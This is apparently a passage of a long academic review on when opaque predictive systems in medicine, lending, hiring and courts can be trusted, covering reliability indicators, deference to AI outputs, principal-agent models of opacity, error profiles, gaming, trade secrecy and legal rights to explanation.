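Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, noticed that Durán and Jongsma seem to contradict themselves by saying that their theory doesn't require transparency but elsewhere calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient". Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, takes the second statement as their view. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, instead present their theory as an alternative to transparency.

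Véliz and colleagues raise a more damaging objection, that a system can become unreliable without anybody noticing. They imagine one that has learned to associate living near a toxic factory with severe cancer. The factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system still treats people from that district as high-risk and so overdiagnoses them. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have become a threat, and because the tumours are gone, nobody can see that the operations were unnecessary. They say that only randomised trials would reveal this, not the proposed indicators.

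Durán and Jongsma answer that their list of indicators is not meant to be complete. Others can be added, such as measures of how uncertain a system's outputs are, and the more merit the indicators have, the more trust is appropriate. Presumably a randomised trial could be added too. But if any objection can be met by adding an indicator, a hospital can't tell from the list when it has enough evidence. And if it is the trial that reveals the overtreatment, the case for using the system again depends largely on the Validation View.

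Véliz and colleagues also worry about value judgements hidden in a system. A recommendation for chemotherapy may rest on the judgement that a longer life is worth a lot of pain, and neither doctor nor patient can check whether it does. Durán and Jongsma had proposed that systems show a ranking of suitable treatments, with risks and side effects, so that patients can choose by their own values. This helps, but a ranking by length of life is of little use to a patient who cares most about avoiding pain unless somebody tells her how the treatments are ranked.

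*Response* (2026), published in the Journal of Medical Ethics, is the sharpest criticism. It argues that Durán and Jongsma treat AI as a single thing, mistake unexplained correlations for opacity, and ignore methods that economists and epidemiologists have long used to handle uncertainty and causation. The first charge is partly unfair, since Durán and Jongsma distinguish simple, transparent algorithms from self-learning ones. The objection about causation is stronger. A system may reliably predict who will die without indicating whom a treatment would save, and a doctor usually needs to know whom it would save. *Response* recommends measures such as rigorous validation, published performance figures and clear accountability. None of these requires an explanation of each output, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as good evidence of reliability.

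Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think it leaves out the user. They discuss KIARA, a German project to develop a robot that explores places too dangerous for people, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot might label an object "door, 100%". Its developers know to be careful with that figure, but a novice may take it as certain. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who didn't know this might walk into a contaminated room that looked safe. Because the same output can lead one person reliably to the truth and another into danger, the person and the system have to be reliable together.

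They add that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. Someone who remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays can skip the queue on Friday and come back the next day if a late deposit would mean only a small fine. If a late deposit would be disastrous, he should check the opening hours first. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes affect what he knows, but higher stakes clearly require him to check more before he acts.

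Few users can do this checking themselves, and the people affected usually can't do any of it. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and remain open to criticism from other experts. Developers would have to give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main components, the important design choices, the problems they foresee and what they have done about them. So this view requires some disclosure, even if it doesn't require an explanation of each output. Certifiers would also have to examine how users are trained, because even a perfect map is dangerous if the officer using it misreads it.

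### When to defer to an output

Even when a system is certified, the doctor must still decide what to do when an output contradicts her own judgement. *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap* (2021), another commentary on Durán and Jongsma, accepts opaque systems in clinics but calls blind deference to them neither feasible nor responsible. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two views of how a user should treat the output of a system known to be more reliable than she is. The output should replace her own reasons on the preemption view and be added to them on the total evidence view.

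A simple calculation supports preemption. Suppose that a system gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree in 26 on average, and the system will be right in 18 of those. If the doctor always defers, 90% of the final diagnoses will be right. If she overrules the system in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, the figure falls to 85%. If she could tell exactly when the system was wrong, it would rise to 98%. Overruling therefore improves accuracy only when she can pick out disagreements in which she is more likely to be right than the system.

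Lange offers grounds for picking them out. A user should withhold deference if the case lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has relevant information that the system plausibly lacked. Otherwise she should defer. (Lange calls this a total evidence view, but in an ordinary case, where none of these grounds applies, it works much like preemption.)

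A doctor can often apply these tests without an explanation of the output. The ECG network's only input is the tracing, so if she knows from the patient's blood tests that he is bleeding, she has information the network lacked. She needs a list of the system's inputs to know this, and she needs to know who the system was tested on to recognise a case outside its domain. But if a system takes in the whole medical record, an explanation might be her only way to find out whether a particular fact affected the output. Lange thinks few current systems deserve default deference, and that some closely validated medical imaging tools come nearest.

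### A patient who can't read the evidence

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman comes to one of the Taiwanese hospitals with chest pain. The network flags her, and her doctor wants to keep her in for tests. She would not understand a validation report, so her trust would be warranted only if several things were true of the people she relies on to assess the evidence.

The doctor has to know what a high score means and which patients researchers have tested the system on. *Responsibility beyond design* (Sand, Durán and Jongsma, 2022) says doctors should also know the range of reasonable outputs, watch for a decline in the system's accuracy, and notice when their own skills are fading. In interviews reported in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, some doctors said they might be reluctant to use a system if they didn't understand how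 it reached its conclusions, but they didn't necessarily want to understand every parameter. They wanted enough of an explanation to act responsibly. Acting responsibly is hard if the system sends so many alerts that nobody has time to verify them.

The hospital must have checked that the alert works on its own patients, and be ready to switch it off if it stops working. The developer must have reported its failures as well as its successes. A certifier or regulator must have seen the evidence, understood it, and been free to refuse approval. If each of these four parties independently has a 95% chance of having done its job, the chance that all of them did is only about 81%. A long chain is a weakness if each party merely repeats what the previous one said, but the parties can make it a strength by checking one another. For example, a hospital that tests the alert on its own patients can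 discover that the developer exaggerated.

Even if all these people are competent and honest, the patient needs some evidence of it, or her trust is right only by luck. She can't assess the network, but she may know that the doctor holds a licence and could lose it, that an independent body approved the alert, and that newspapers are free to report such bodies' failures. She can also ask whether anyone has tested the alert on people like her, and notice whether she gets a straight answer. Such evidence can mislead. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification, and her patients had no obvious reason to doubt her.

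If all this holds, the patient can reasonably accept the tests without understanding the score. Her trust can replace her own understanding, but not the testing of the alert. Hardwig's layman is justified because the expert he relies on has good reasons, and for an opaque system those reasons are largely test results. If nobody had tested the alert, even the most conscientious doctor in Taiwan would have had little evidence to pass on to her. At the private clinic abroad, the evidence and the staff might be just as good, but a patient would still have to wonder whether the doctor was ordering extra tests for her sake or because the clinic earns money from each one.

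## The view that opacity is tolerable only as far as interests align

The clinic's patient has what economists call a principal-agent problem. The clinic, as agent, acts for her and knows more than she does, while she is the principal, whose interests ought to come first. She could let the clinic choose the alert threshold without much worry if it earned nothing from extra tests, but it earns money from each one. Some economists and lawyers conclude that people should accept an opaque system only as far as the decider, pursuing its own interests, would choose roughly the same rule they would.

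### Trust as a belief about interests

The political theorist Russell Hardin built an account of trust on this idea. In a passage that InterPARES Trust quotes, he explains that I trust you because I think you value our relationship and so have your own reason to look after my interests. He called this encapsulated interest, because "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". Cook, in *Trust in Society*, adds that trust on this account always has three parts: A trusts B to do X. I might trust you to feed my cat but not to drive my car. B's reason for looking after A's interests may be affection for A or a wish to keep dealing with A, but a purely moral reason doesn't count.

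The account fits a patient and her family doctor, who would like to keep her as a patient for years, but it fits a refused loan applicant badly because the lender has no relationship with her to protect. If the lender refuses too many people like her, it may never find out how much business it lost.

Cook also describes a rival account by David Messick and Roderick Kramer, in which trusting someone means expecting them to follow ordinary ethical rules, such as telling the truth and keeping promises. On this account, an honest lender could deserve trust even when its interests conflict with the applicant's. This is surely true of some people, and many doctors would refuse to order useless tests no matter how much they earned from them. But a patient who has never met the clinic's owners is likely to know less about their honesty than about how the clinic makes its money.

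The philosopher Lawrence Becker objects that Hardin's kind of trust is only knowledge of other people and power over them. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks Becker oversimplifies. But if trust did come down to such knowledge, that would be an advantage for opaque systems, because an outsider can learn how a clinic earns its money without understanding the network.

Aligned interests don't make anyone competent. A father may care more than any doctor about his sick child's recovery, but his diagnosis is still unreliable. The economic version of this view therefore assumes that the agent can build a good system, and concerns how much harm he can do with it if his goals differ slightly from the principal's.

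### What the principal can control

Blattner and colleagues answer this with a mathematical model. A principal, such as a regulator, lets an agent, such as a lender, choose a function *f* that gives each applicant a score. She can't inspect *f* because it is too complex or the agent keeps it secret. She can see only a simple description of it, the weighted sum of a few variables that best approximates the scores. Statisticians call this the projection of *f* onto those variables. It is a post hoc explanation, much like the function *h* described earlier.

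The principal moves first and announces what the weights in this description must be. The agent then picks any function he likes, provided that its description has those weights. He wants his predictions to be as accurate as possible, in the sense of having the smallest average squared error. Proposition 1 of the paper says that he will choose

*f*(*x*) = *x*_S′β^P + *r*^A(*x*)

The first term is the sum of the visible variables *x*_S, each multiplied by its weight from β^P, the list of weights the principal demanded. The second term is what remains of the agent's preferred function after removing everything the visible variables can reproduce. The principal therefore controls how the visible variables affect the score, and the agent controls the rest. Because the remainder is uncorrelated with the visible variables, the agent's squared error splits into two parts. Changing the weights alters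 one part and gives the agent no reason to change the other.

She could instead ban opaque functions and allow only an interpretable model, a weighted sum of the visible variables with weights that she dictates. To compare the two policies, write *f*^A for the function the agent would choose if left alone and *f*^P for the one the principal would like. Suppose that they care about the same applicants and disagree only about these targets. Under the ban, the score is *x*_S′β for some weights β of her choosing, and even the best weights leave her with a loss of

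min_β E[(*f*^P(*x*) − *x*_S′β)²]

This is the part of her own ideal that the visible variables miss. If she allows an opaque function, Proposition 1 gives her the agent's favourite function with a correction of her choosing in the visible variables. Her loss is then

min_β E[(*f*^A(*x*) − *f*^P(*x*) − *x*_S′β)²]

which is the part of their disagreement that the visible variables miss. She should allow the opaque function when this loss is the smaller of the two.

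This example uses invented numbers and is based on the paper's hiring example. A company's owner has a manager screen job applicants by scoring each applicant's chance of doing well. The owner can see how the scores depend on having a degree, but not how they depend on having a résumé gap. Thirty percent of applicants have a gap, so the variance of this variable is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Having a gap is unrelated to having a degree. The manager takes 0.20 off the score for a gap. The owner would take off less, because applicants with gaps are often women who stopped work to raise children. The owner and the manager agree about everything else.

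| The owner would take off | Her loss if she allows only the degree | Her loss if she allows the opaque score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15² × 0.21 = 0.0047 | 0.05² × 0.21 = 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 0.05² × 0.21 = 0.0005 | 0.15² × 0.21 = 0.0047 |

In the top row, the opaque score typically differs from the one she wants by about 2 points in a hundred (the square root of 0.0005), while the simple model is off by about 7. In the bottom row, the opaque score is off by about 7 and the simple model by about 2. The policies are equally good if she would take off exactly 0.10, half of what the manager takes off. If she thought a gap was a good sign, she would always do better to ban the use of gaps, since ignoring a variable does less harm than counting it in the wrong direction.

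The size of the disagreement matters less here than whether the principal can see it. If the owner could see the gap's effect on the scores, rather than the degree's, she could demand whatever penalty she liked, and her loss from the opaque score would be zero in both rows. Blattner and colleagues call this kind of explanation a targeted explainer, because it describes the part of the function that the two parties disagree about. Most explanation tools are general and are designed to account for as much of the score as possible. If degree and gap had equally large effects on the score, a general tool would report the degree's effect, because the degree varies more among applicants, and the owner would learn only about something she and the manager already agree on. So the view as I stated it for the clinic is slightly too strict, because opacity can be tolerable even when interests diverge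 a good deal, provided that somebody can observe and correct the divergence.

In the model, a difference in patient populations need not cause conflict between developer and user. Suppose a developer designs a screening tool for the average hospital, and a particular hospital has unusually old patients. Both want the best estimate for each patient, and a sufficiently flexible function can provide it for young and old alike. If the hospital insisted on a tool that used only blood pressure, the two would conflict, because the best single weight for blood pressure depends on the mix of patients. The argument assumes that the developer has plenty of data on every kind of patient. A developer who had seen very few eighty-year-olds would have to guess about them, however flexible the function.

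The model also assumes that the agent wants only accuracy. A lender who wanted to exclude some group could give the visible variables exactly the weights the regulator demanded and use the hidden ones to exclude that group.

### The credit study

To see whether the theory matters in practice, Blattner and colleagues took the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They played the part of a lender and used more than 200,000 of the files to train boosted trees, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. The trees predicted from 518 variables whether a borrower would repay, and the remaining files served for validation. The imaginary lender approved everyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%. Left alone, it approved white applicants more often than minority applicants, by about 4.5 percentage points. (The researchers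 inferred who belonged to a minority from names and addresses.)

The imaginary regulator wanted a smaller difference between the groups' average scores. She could constrain the lender through a five-variable explanation or allow only a simple five-variable model.

| Lender's system | Approval gap, in points | Share of the variation in repayment predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 28% |
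| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 21% |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 21% |
| Simple, weights chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 15% |
| Simple, weights chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 12% |

(The shares in the last column follow from the prediction errors the paper reports.) The general explanation used the variables that best predict repayment, such as the percentage of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted explanation used the variables that best predict minority status, such as the average limit on a person's cards. With the targeted explanation, the complex system had almost no approval gap and still predicted repayment better than either simple model.

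The paper's introduction says that a very simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point, but its table of results shows the gap falling *to* 1.0 point if the regulator chooses the weights and to 1.8 if the lender does. Simple models therefore did much more for equality than the introduction suggests, and their main weakness was poor prediction. Five variables is also a severe limit. A plain weighted sum of all 518 variables predicted 26% of the variation, nearly as much as the trees, so most of the complex system's advantage came from having more information, not from combining it in a complicated way. Few people could follow a sum with 518 terms, though. Repeating the comparison with ten and twenty variables gave a similar pattern.

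By the regulator's standards, the lender's opaque, unconstrained system was only marginally better than the best simple model. In a second test, she cared about how accurate the scores would be in a recession, and there the unconstrained system was slightly worse than her simple model, with an average squared error of 0.178 against 0.175. Constraining it through either kind of explanation reduced the error to about 0.156, but raised the lender's error in normal times from 0.093 to at least 0.123.

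I would not put too much weight on the exact figures, because the study is a simulation in which the lender obeyed the regulator perfectly. The paper calls the result an improvement for everyone, but "everyone" includes only the lender and the regulator. An applicant just below the threshold might have preferred the unconstrained system, and she would not have learned from any of these systems why the lender refused her.

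### Error profiles as warning signs

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) start with the general public, a weaker principal than a regulator who can dictate weights, and one that often doesn't know that anything is wrong. They count government agencies as the public's agents because agencies exercise authority that the public has given them. More controversially, they also count private lenders, employers and landlords, because the law gives these firms duties to the public, such as the duty not to discriminate. Most lenders would probably say they are agents of their shareholders first, which is why their interests can be called misaligned with the public's.

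On this account, interests can diverge at two points, the first of which is the design of the system. A developer may put too little effort into accuracy because nobody can tell how much better the system could have been, or may concentrate on avoiding the mistakes that attract blame. Court officials look bad when a released defendant commits a crime, but hardly anybody notices when a defendant is jailed needlessly, so a system that suited the officials would detain too many people. Automation doesn't remove this problem, because somebody still has to design or buy the system. Amazon once used its own past hiring, which had favoured men, to train a program to screen job applications, and the program disadvantaged women.

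Deciders' interests also diverge from the public's on disclosure. A decider who reveals how a system works risks lawsuits, embarrassment and competition, while most of the benefits go to other people. So deciders are likely to keep more secret than the public would want, even when they have some good reasons for secrecy.

Cofone and Strandburg propose that deciders publish an error profile so that the public can detect a badly designed system without seeing inside it. The profile shows how often the system makes each kind of mistake, for people in general and for each social group. For a loan, the mistakes are refusing somebody who would have repaid and approving somebody who won't. A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. A system that is wrong about 10% of all applicants might be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another, if the second group makes up a little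 over a fifth of the total. Groups with equal error rates can also differ in the kind of error they face. The COMPAS program was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants and wrongly predicted no reoffending more often for white defendants.

A decider may have a good reason to make one kind of error much more often than the other. Criminal courts are supposed to acquit many guilty people to avoid convicting an innocent one, and a benefits office might reasonably give food stamps to some families who don't need them so that it misses fewer who do. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want a large imbalance to create a rebuttable presumption, meaning that courts and regulators would assume a conflict of interest until the decider justified the imbalance. A decider that couldn't do so would have to disclose more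 about the system.

The decider should be able to rebut the presumption, because a disparity can arise without any misalignment. For example, a lender might receive applications from two groups of 100 people and approve only those with high scores. In both groups, 80% of people with high scores would repay, and so would 20% of people with low scores. In group A, 50 people have high scores, so 50 people would repay and the lender refuses 10 of them, or 20%. In group B, only 20 have high scores, so 32 people would repay and the lender refuses 16 of them, or 50%. The lender has applied the same rule to everyone, and a given score means the same thing in both groups. The disparity may arise because the people in group B are poorer, or because the lender never bothered to collect the data that would have identified the good borrowers among them. The error profile looks the same in both cases,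 so somebody has to ask which explanation is right.

The same caution applies to one of the paper's examples, PredPol, a program that predicted crimes for police departments. Depending on the type of crime, between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms. Cofone and Strandburg attribute this to the interests of the police, who complain if a program misses a crime but not if it flags one wrongly. They may be right, but crimes are rare in any particular place and hour, so even a program designed with the best intentions would raise many false alarms.

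Deciders may also object that they don't know their error rates. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg answer that deciders can estimate these rates, for example by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, and should publish their method along with the figures. If they can't make even an estimate, they can publish how many people in each group the system accepted and refused. Cofone and Strandburg think the public has reason to be suspicious of a decider who hasn't tried to estimate the errors of an important system.

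### When gaming and trade secrets justify secrecy

Decision-makers often say that people would game a system if they knew how it worked, and sometimes this is plainly true. If a tax office announced that it audits everybody who deducts more than a certain amount, dishonest taxpayers would deduct just under that amount. New York City's education officials gave a similar reason, along with trade secrecy, for not telling parents how the school admissions lottery works.

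Gaming means making oneself look more deserving than one is. A job applicant who lies about her experience is gaming the system. One who removes signs of her sex from her application, because the system wrongly counts them against her, is correcting its error, and one who takes a course in the required software has become a better candidate. All of them acted on information about the system, but only the lie makes its decisions worse. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four things are true:

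- The score is a loose enough proxy for what the decider really wants to know.
- People can change the characteristics that the decider discloses.
- Changing them costs less than the favourable decision is worth.
- The change improves the score without making the person more deserving.

Age and criminal record fail the second test because nobody can change them at will. The ECG tracing mostly fails it too, and a patient would have little reason to fake one anyway.

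Trade secrecy has a different rationale: fewer developers would do research if competitors could copy the resulting system immediately. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every system that a company would like to keep secret. A government that builds its own system has no competitors, and one that orders a system to its own specifications has already paid for the research in the price. The law also limits trade secrets by letting competitors take a product apart or invent it independently, but neither is easy with a predictive system, because its outputs are scattered among thousands of applicants and the organisation making the decisions may own the only useful data. The secret can therefore last much longer than the developer needs to recover its costs. And secrecy rewards good research only if customers can recognise a good product, which they can't do if they know nothing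 about its errors.

According to Cofone and Strandburg, the strength of these arguments depends on how good the system is. If a system makes few errors of either kind in any group, that suggests the developer did honest work, so the public has less need to look inside. Such a system is also usually hard to game. A charity that wants devoted employees could look for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, and hardly anyone would do that just to get the job. Many people would volunteer for ten hours in total to get it, but that would be a poor test of devotion. Some accurate methods, however, stop working once they are known. If the police identify gang members by watching who enters the gang's hideout, the method may be almost perfect until the gang hears of it and moves. The case for trade secrecy is also strongest for a good commercial system, since it probably took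 a lot of money to build and would be tempting to copy.

A system at the other extreme makes many mistakes of both kinds. It may still be acceptable if a better one would cost too much, as when a school with too many applicants holds a lottery. But the decider should have to say so, and there is little reason to keep the system secret. Competitors would gain nothing by copying it, and applicants who learned how to influence it would be about as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one. This last step seems to me too quick, because a poor system that refuses most undeserving applicants still does some good, and it could do less if they all learned how to influence it. The argument better supports replacing the system than the claim that publishing its details is harmless.

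Most of the difficult disputes concern systems of moderate quality, whose scores are loose enough to game but which also make enough mistakes that honest people would benefit from knowing how they work. A decider's errors can help test whether its worry about gaming is sincere. Gaming produces undeserved approvals, so if a lender already approves many people who don't repay, and seems content with that, its sudden fear of gaming is hard to believe. If it approves very few of them, the fear is more credible, though it is probably also refusing many good borrowers who could use the information to put things right. Disclosure can also make inequality worse, since richer applicants can pay for advice on how to raise their scores. Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret system that people could game is sometimes the best available, because a system that nobody could game would be too inaccurate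 or too expensive.

### Showing different things to different people

Even then, the decider can disclose different information to different people. The public can see the system's error profile, its purpose and a description of its training data. An applicant can learn about the characteristics she can't fake. An independent auditor, a government agency or a court can examine the rest under a duty of confidentiality, so that neither applicants nor competitors see it. Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosing information in stages, with each disclosure depending on whether the previous one revealed a problem. They also admit that every auditor is another agent with his own interests, particularly if the company he inspects pays him.

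The private clinic's interests, for example, diverge from the patient's on one point, how many people it sends for tests. A general explanation of the network, such as a map showing that it is sensitive to the P wave, would not help an insurer or a health inspector judge that. They would learn more by asking what threshold the clinic uses, what share of its patients get an alert, and how many of the extra tests find anything. If the clinic flags twice as many patients as the military hospitals in Taiwan, and its patients are no sicker, it should explain why. It could do so without explaining why the network flagged any particular patient.

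## The view that people are owed reasons however good the results

Suppose the clinic publishes all of this, its alert works, its staff are honest, and it no longer earns anything from extra tests. It then meets all three conditions, but its patients still can't find out why the network flagged them. Several philosophers think that decision-makers sometimes owe people reasons even when these conditions are met. They rarely focus on hospital alerts and write mostly about employers, welfare offices, lenders and courts, which can refuse people things or punish them.

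### Planning and holding institutions to account

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The model was complex and its developer kept it secret, so dismissed teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

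Her argument rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People who live under an institution's rules need to be able to tell those in charge what matters to them, plan around the rules, and challenge mistakes. These abilities support one another. For example, people have little reason to spend years qualifying for a post if an error might keep them out and they couldn't get it corrected.

Accuracy doesn't meet this need. Even if IMPACT had always identified the worst teachers correctly, a teacher dismissed in June would have wanted to know the previous September what to do differently.

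Vredenburgh holds that an interest like this becomes a right only if it is important and under threat, nothing else would protect it equally well, and the burden of protecting it is tolerable. She applies the argument to institutions that give some people authority over others and that nobody can reasonably avoid.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfair treatment protects people less well than an explanation does. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a parent, and a test result alone helps only people who already know what to suspect. If the employer had been required to explain why the test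 was relevant to the job, any applicant would have had something to challenge.

She asks only that the decider state its rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, and tell people what generally helps to satisfy them. Her example is Robodebt, an Australian programme for recovering welfare overpayments, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, so benefits they properly received while out of work would look like an overpayment. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own file.

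But Robodebt's rule was simple, and a neural network may have no such rule to publish. Vredenburgh suggests providing simplified models of the network and experts, free of charge, who would help people the way a caseworker tells a claimant which signature is missing. Some systems may remain too complex even for that. She would forbid the use of such a system if people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules and it either imposes serious harms or decides who gets what they are entitled to.

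### Explanations that governments owe to citizens

Vredenburgh attributes the complaint to the person affected, but Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks everybody else has a complaint too. He starts from the power that predictive systems give the people who control them. The head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions across the United States by telling the engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures and courts.

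Lazar holds that good results settle only what power is used for. Citizens should also ask whether officials have any right to that power and how they use it, including whether they follow public rules and accept challenges. Lazar's publicity requirement is that, in a democracy, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out the answers.

Lazar illustrates it with a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter she didn't drop. He is a constable, but neither of them can prove it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives her any reason to obey. One could reply that the constable does have authority and she merely has a good excuse for ignoring him, but if every resident had that excuse, the town would have gained nothing by appointing constables.

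Defenders of opaque systems point out that most patients would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that people could use the same argument to defend a wise and kindly dictator. He also thinks the medical example persuades people because trials can measure the results, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. The other views rely on these three conditions. Lazar accepts that they help to show when people can tolerate opacity, but he thinks they are often missing when governments and companies use predictive systems.

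He goes too far in saying that randomised trials could not conceivably test a program that predicts rearrest. His reason is that nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The Dane County trial could not show that either, but it did give evidence on whether such a program's scores improved a judge's decisions.

Even if a court met all three conditions, Lazar would probably still ask it for an explanation, judging by the argument about the dictator, because a court governs people and a doctor who receives an alert does not. The court would owe its explanation mainly to the political community, and could sometimes give the sensitive parts to elected representatives in private. It would have to say which rules and data it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible. Lazar says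 explicitly that this doesn't require a technical account of how an inscrutable model works.

### Choosing a treatment together

Holm bases the medical version of the argument on the ideal of shared decision-making, in which the doctor and patient share the best available evidence and the doctor helps the patient work out what she prefers. He presents this ideal as part of evidence-based medicine, which asks doctors to combine research with their own expertise and the patient's values. Bjerring and Busch's breast cancer patient misses out on shared decision-making when nobody can tell her why the system recommends removing both breasts.

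Better forecasts would give her some of what she lacks. If the system also estimated her chance of surviving ten years with each treatment, and researchers had validated those estimates, she could weigh a longer life against a more drastic operation without knowing how the system worked.

She still couldn't question its assumptions. Perhaps it favours removing both breasts because women with records like hers often miss their follow-up scans. If she knew that, she could promise to attend every scan, and a smaller operation might become the better choice. She couldn't learn from the forecasts alone that this was possible.

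Because Holm limits his claim to shared decisions, it hardly touches the ECG alert unless the extra attention leads to a risky procedure.

### Weighing a score without its reasons

The people who make decisions also need reasons. Many defenders of predictive systems say that a person should make the final decision and overrule the system when it is wrong. To do that well, that person has to combine the system's output with their own knowledge.

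Suppose a program puts a defendant's risk of reoffending at 40%, the judge knows that he has a drug problem, and a drug problem triples the odds of reoffending. If the score doesn't account for the drug problem, the judge should move from odds of 40 to 60 to odds of 120 to 60, which is a risk of 67%. If the score already accounts for it in full, she should stay at 40%. The developer of COMPAS publishes the kinds of facts that go into its scores, including drug history, but not how much each fact adds. A judge could therefore know that drug history went into the score and still not know whether to adjust the score.

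*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) collects experiments in which people used accurate systems badly. In one, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and paid them for correct answers. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Others gave an answer, saw the verdict of a system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answer. Their final answers were right only 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed.

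People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with a system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

These results undermine the assumption that an accurate system plus a human reviewer must produce accurate decisions. They are weaker evidence that hidden reasons caused the inaccurate decisions, since a recruiter who wants to save effort may not read an explanation either. Buijsman argues that good explanations would make outputs easier to check, although he admits that the usual explanation tools have shown little benefit so far. He also concedes that if an opaque system still improves the final decisions, nobody can object to it based on its results.

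### Two American cases

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied heavily on the judge's ability to weigh a score. Eric Loomis objected that COMPAS was secret, that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the program wrongly took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It thought it was enough that outside studies had checked the program's accuracy and that Loomis could see his scores and his own questionnaire answers. It said that taking account of sex made the predictions more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women.

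The court did rule that a score must not be the deciding factor in a sentence, and that judges must receive a written warning about the program's possible faults, including doubts about how it classifies minority defendants. It also said that judges should feel free to disagree with the score. But the warning is of limited use in a particular case, because the judge learns from it that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low.

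Teachers in Houston had more success in court the following year. Their school district rated them with software that estimated how much each teacher had raised students' test scores, and it used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. The software company kept its formulas secret. The teachers sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district had admitted that anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong. It also wouldn't promptly correct a wrong score, since recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

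The same judge rejected the teachers' argument that the ratings were too irrational for the district to use at all. So a public employer could use a crude measure, but it couldn't dismiss people based on one they had no way to check. He also did not think the company had to reveal its formulas. If the secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was for the district to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

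Oddly, teachers facing dismissal got more protection than a man facing prison. The Wisconsin court would say that Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job largely because of her score. That difference is real, but it depends on judges being able to tell how much a score has influenced them.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes a long legal controversy over whether this amounts to a right to explanation. Companies could argue that a credit agency only produces a score and that the lender makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit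 agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, but the ruling left open how much the agency must explain.

The CJEU took up that question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court ruled that an agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the agency might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

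An agency could do this even with a very opaque model, by changing the customer's income in the file and running the model again, so the ruling doesn't require anyone to use an interpretable model. The customer can use the information to plan, and she has a chance to notice if the agency has her income wrong.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not impose such a blanket rule. An agency that claims secrecy must show the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the customer may see. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, concludes that laws need revising if they automatically let trade secrets block access. Unlike the Houston judge, who protected the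 secret and questioned the use of the scores instead, the CJEU allows the use to continue but requires an independent examination of the secret.

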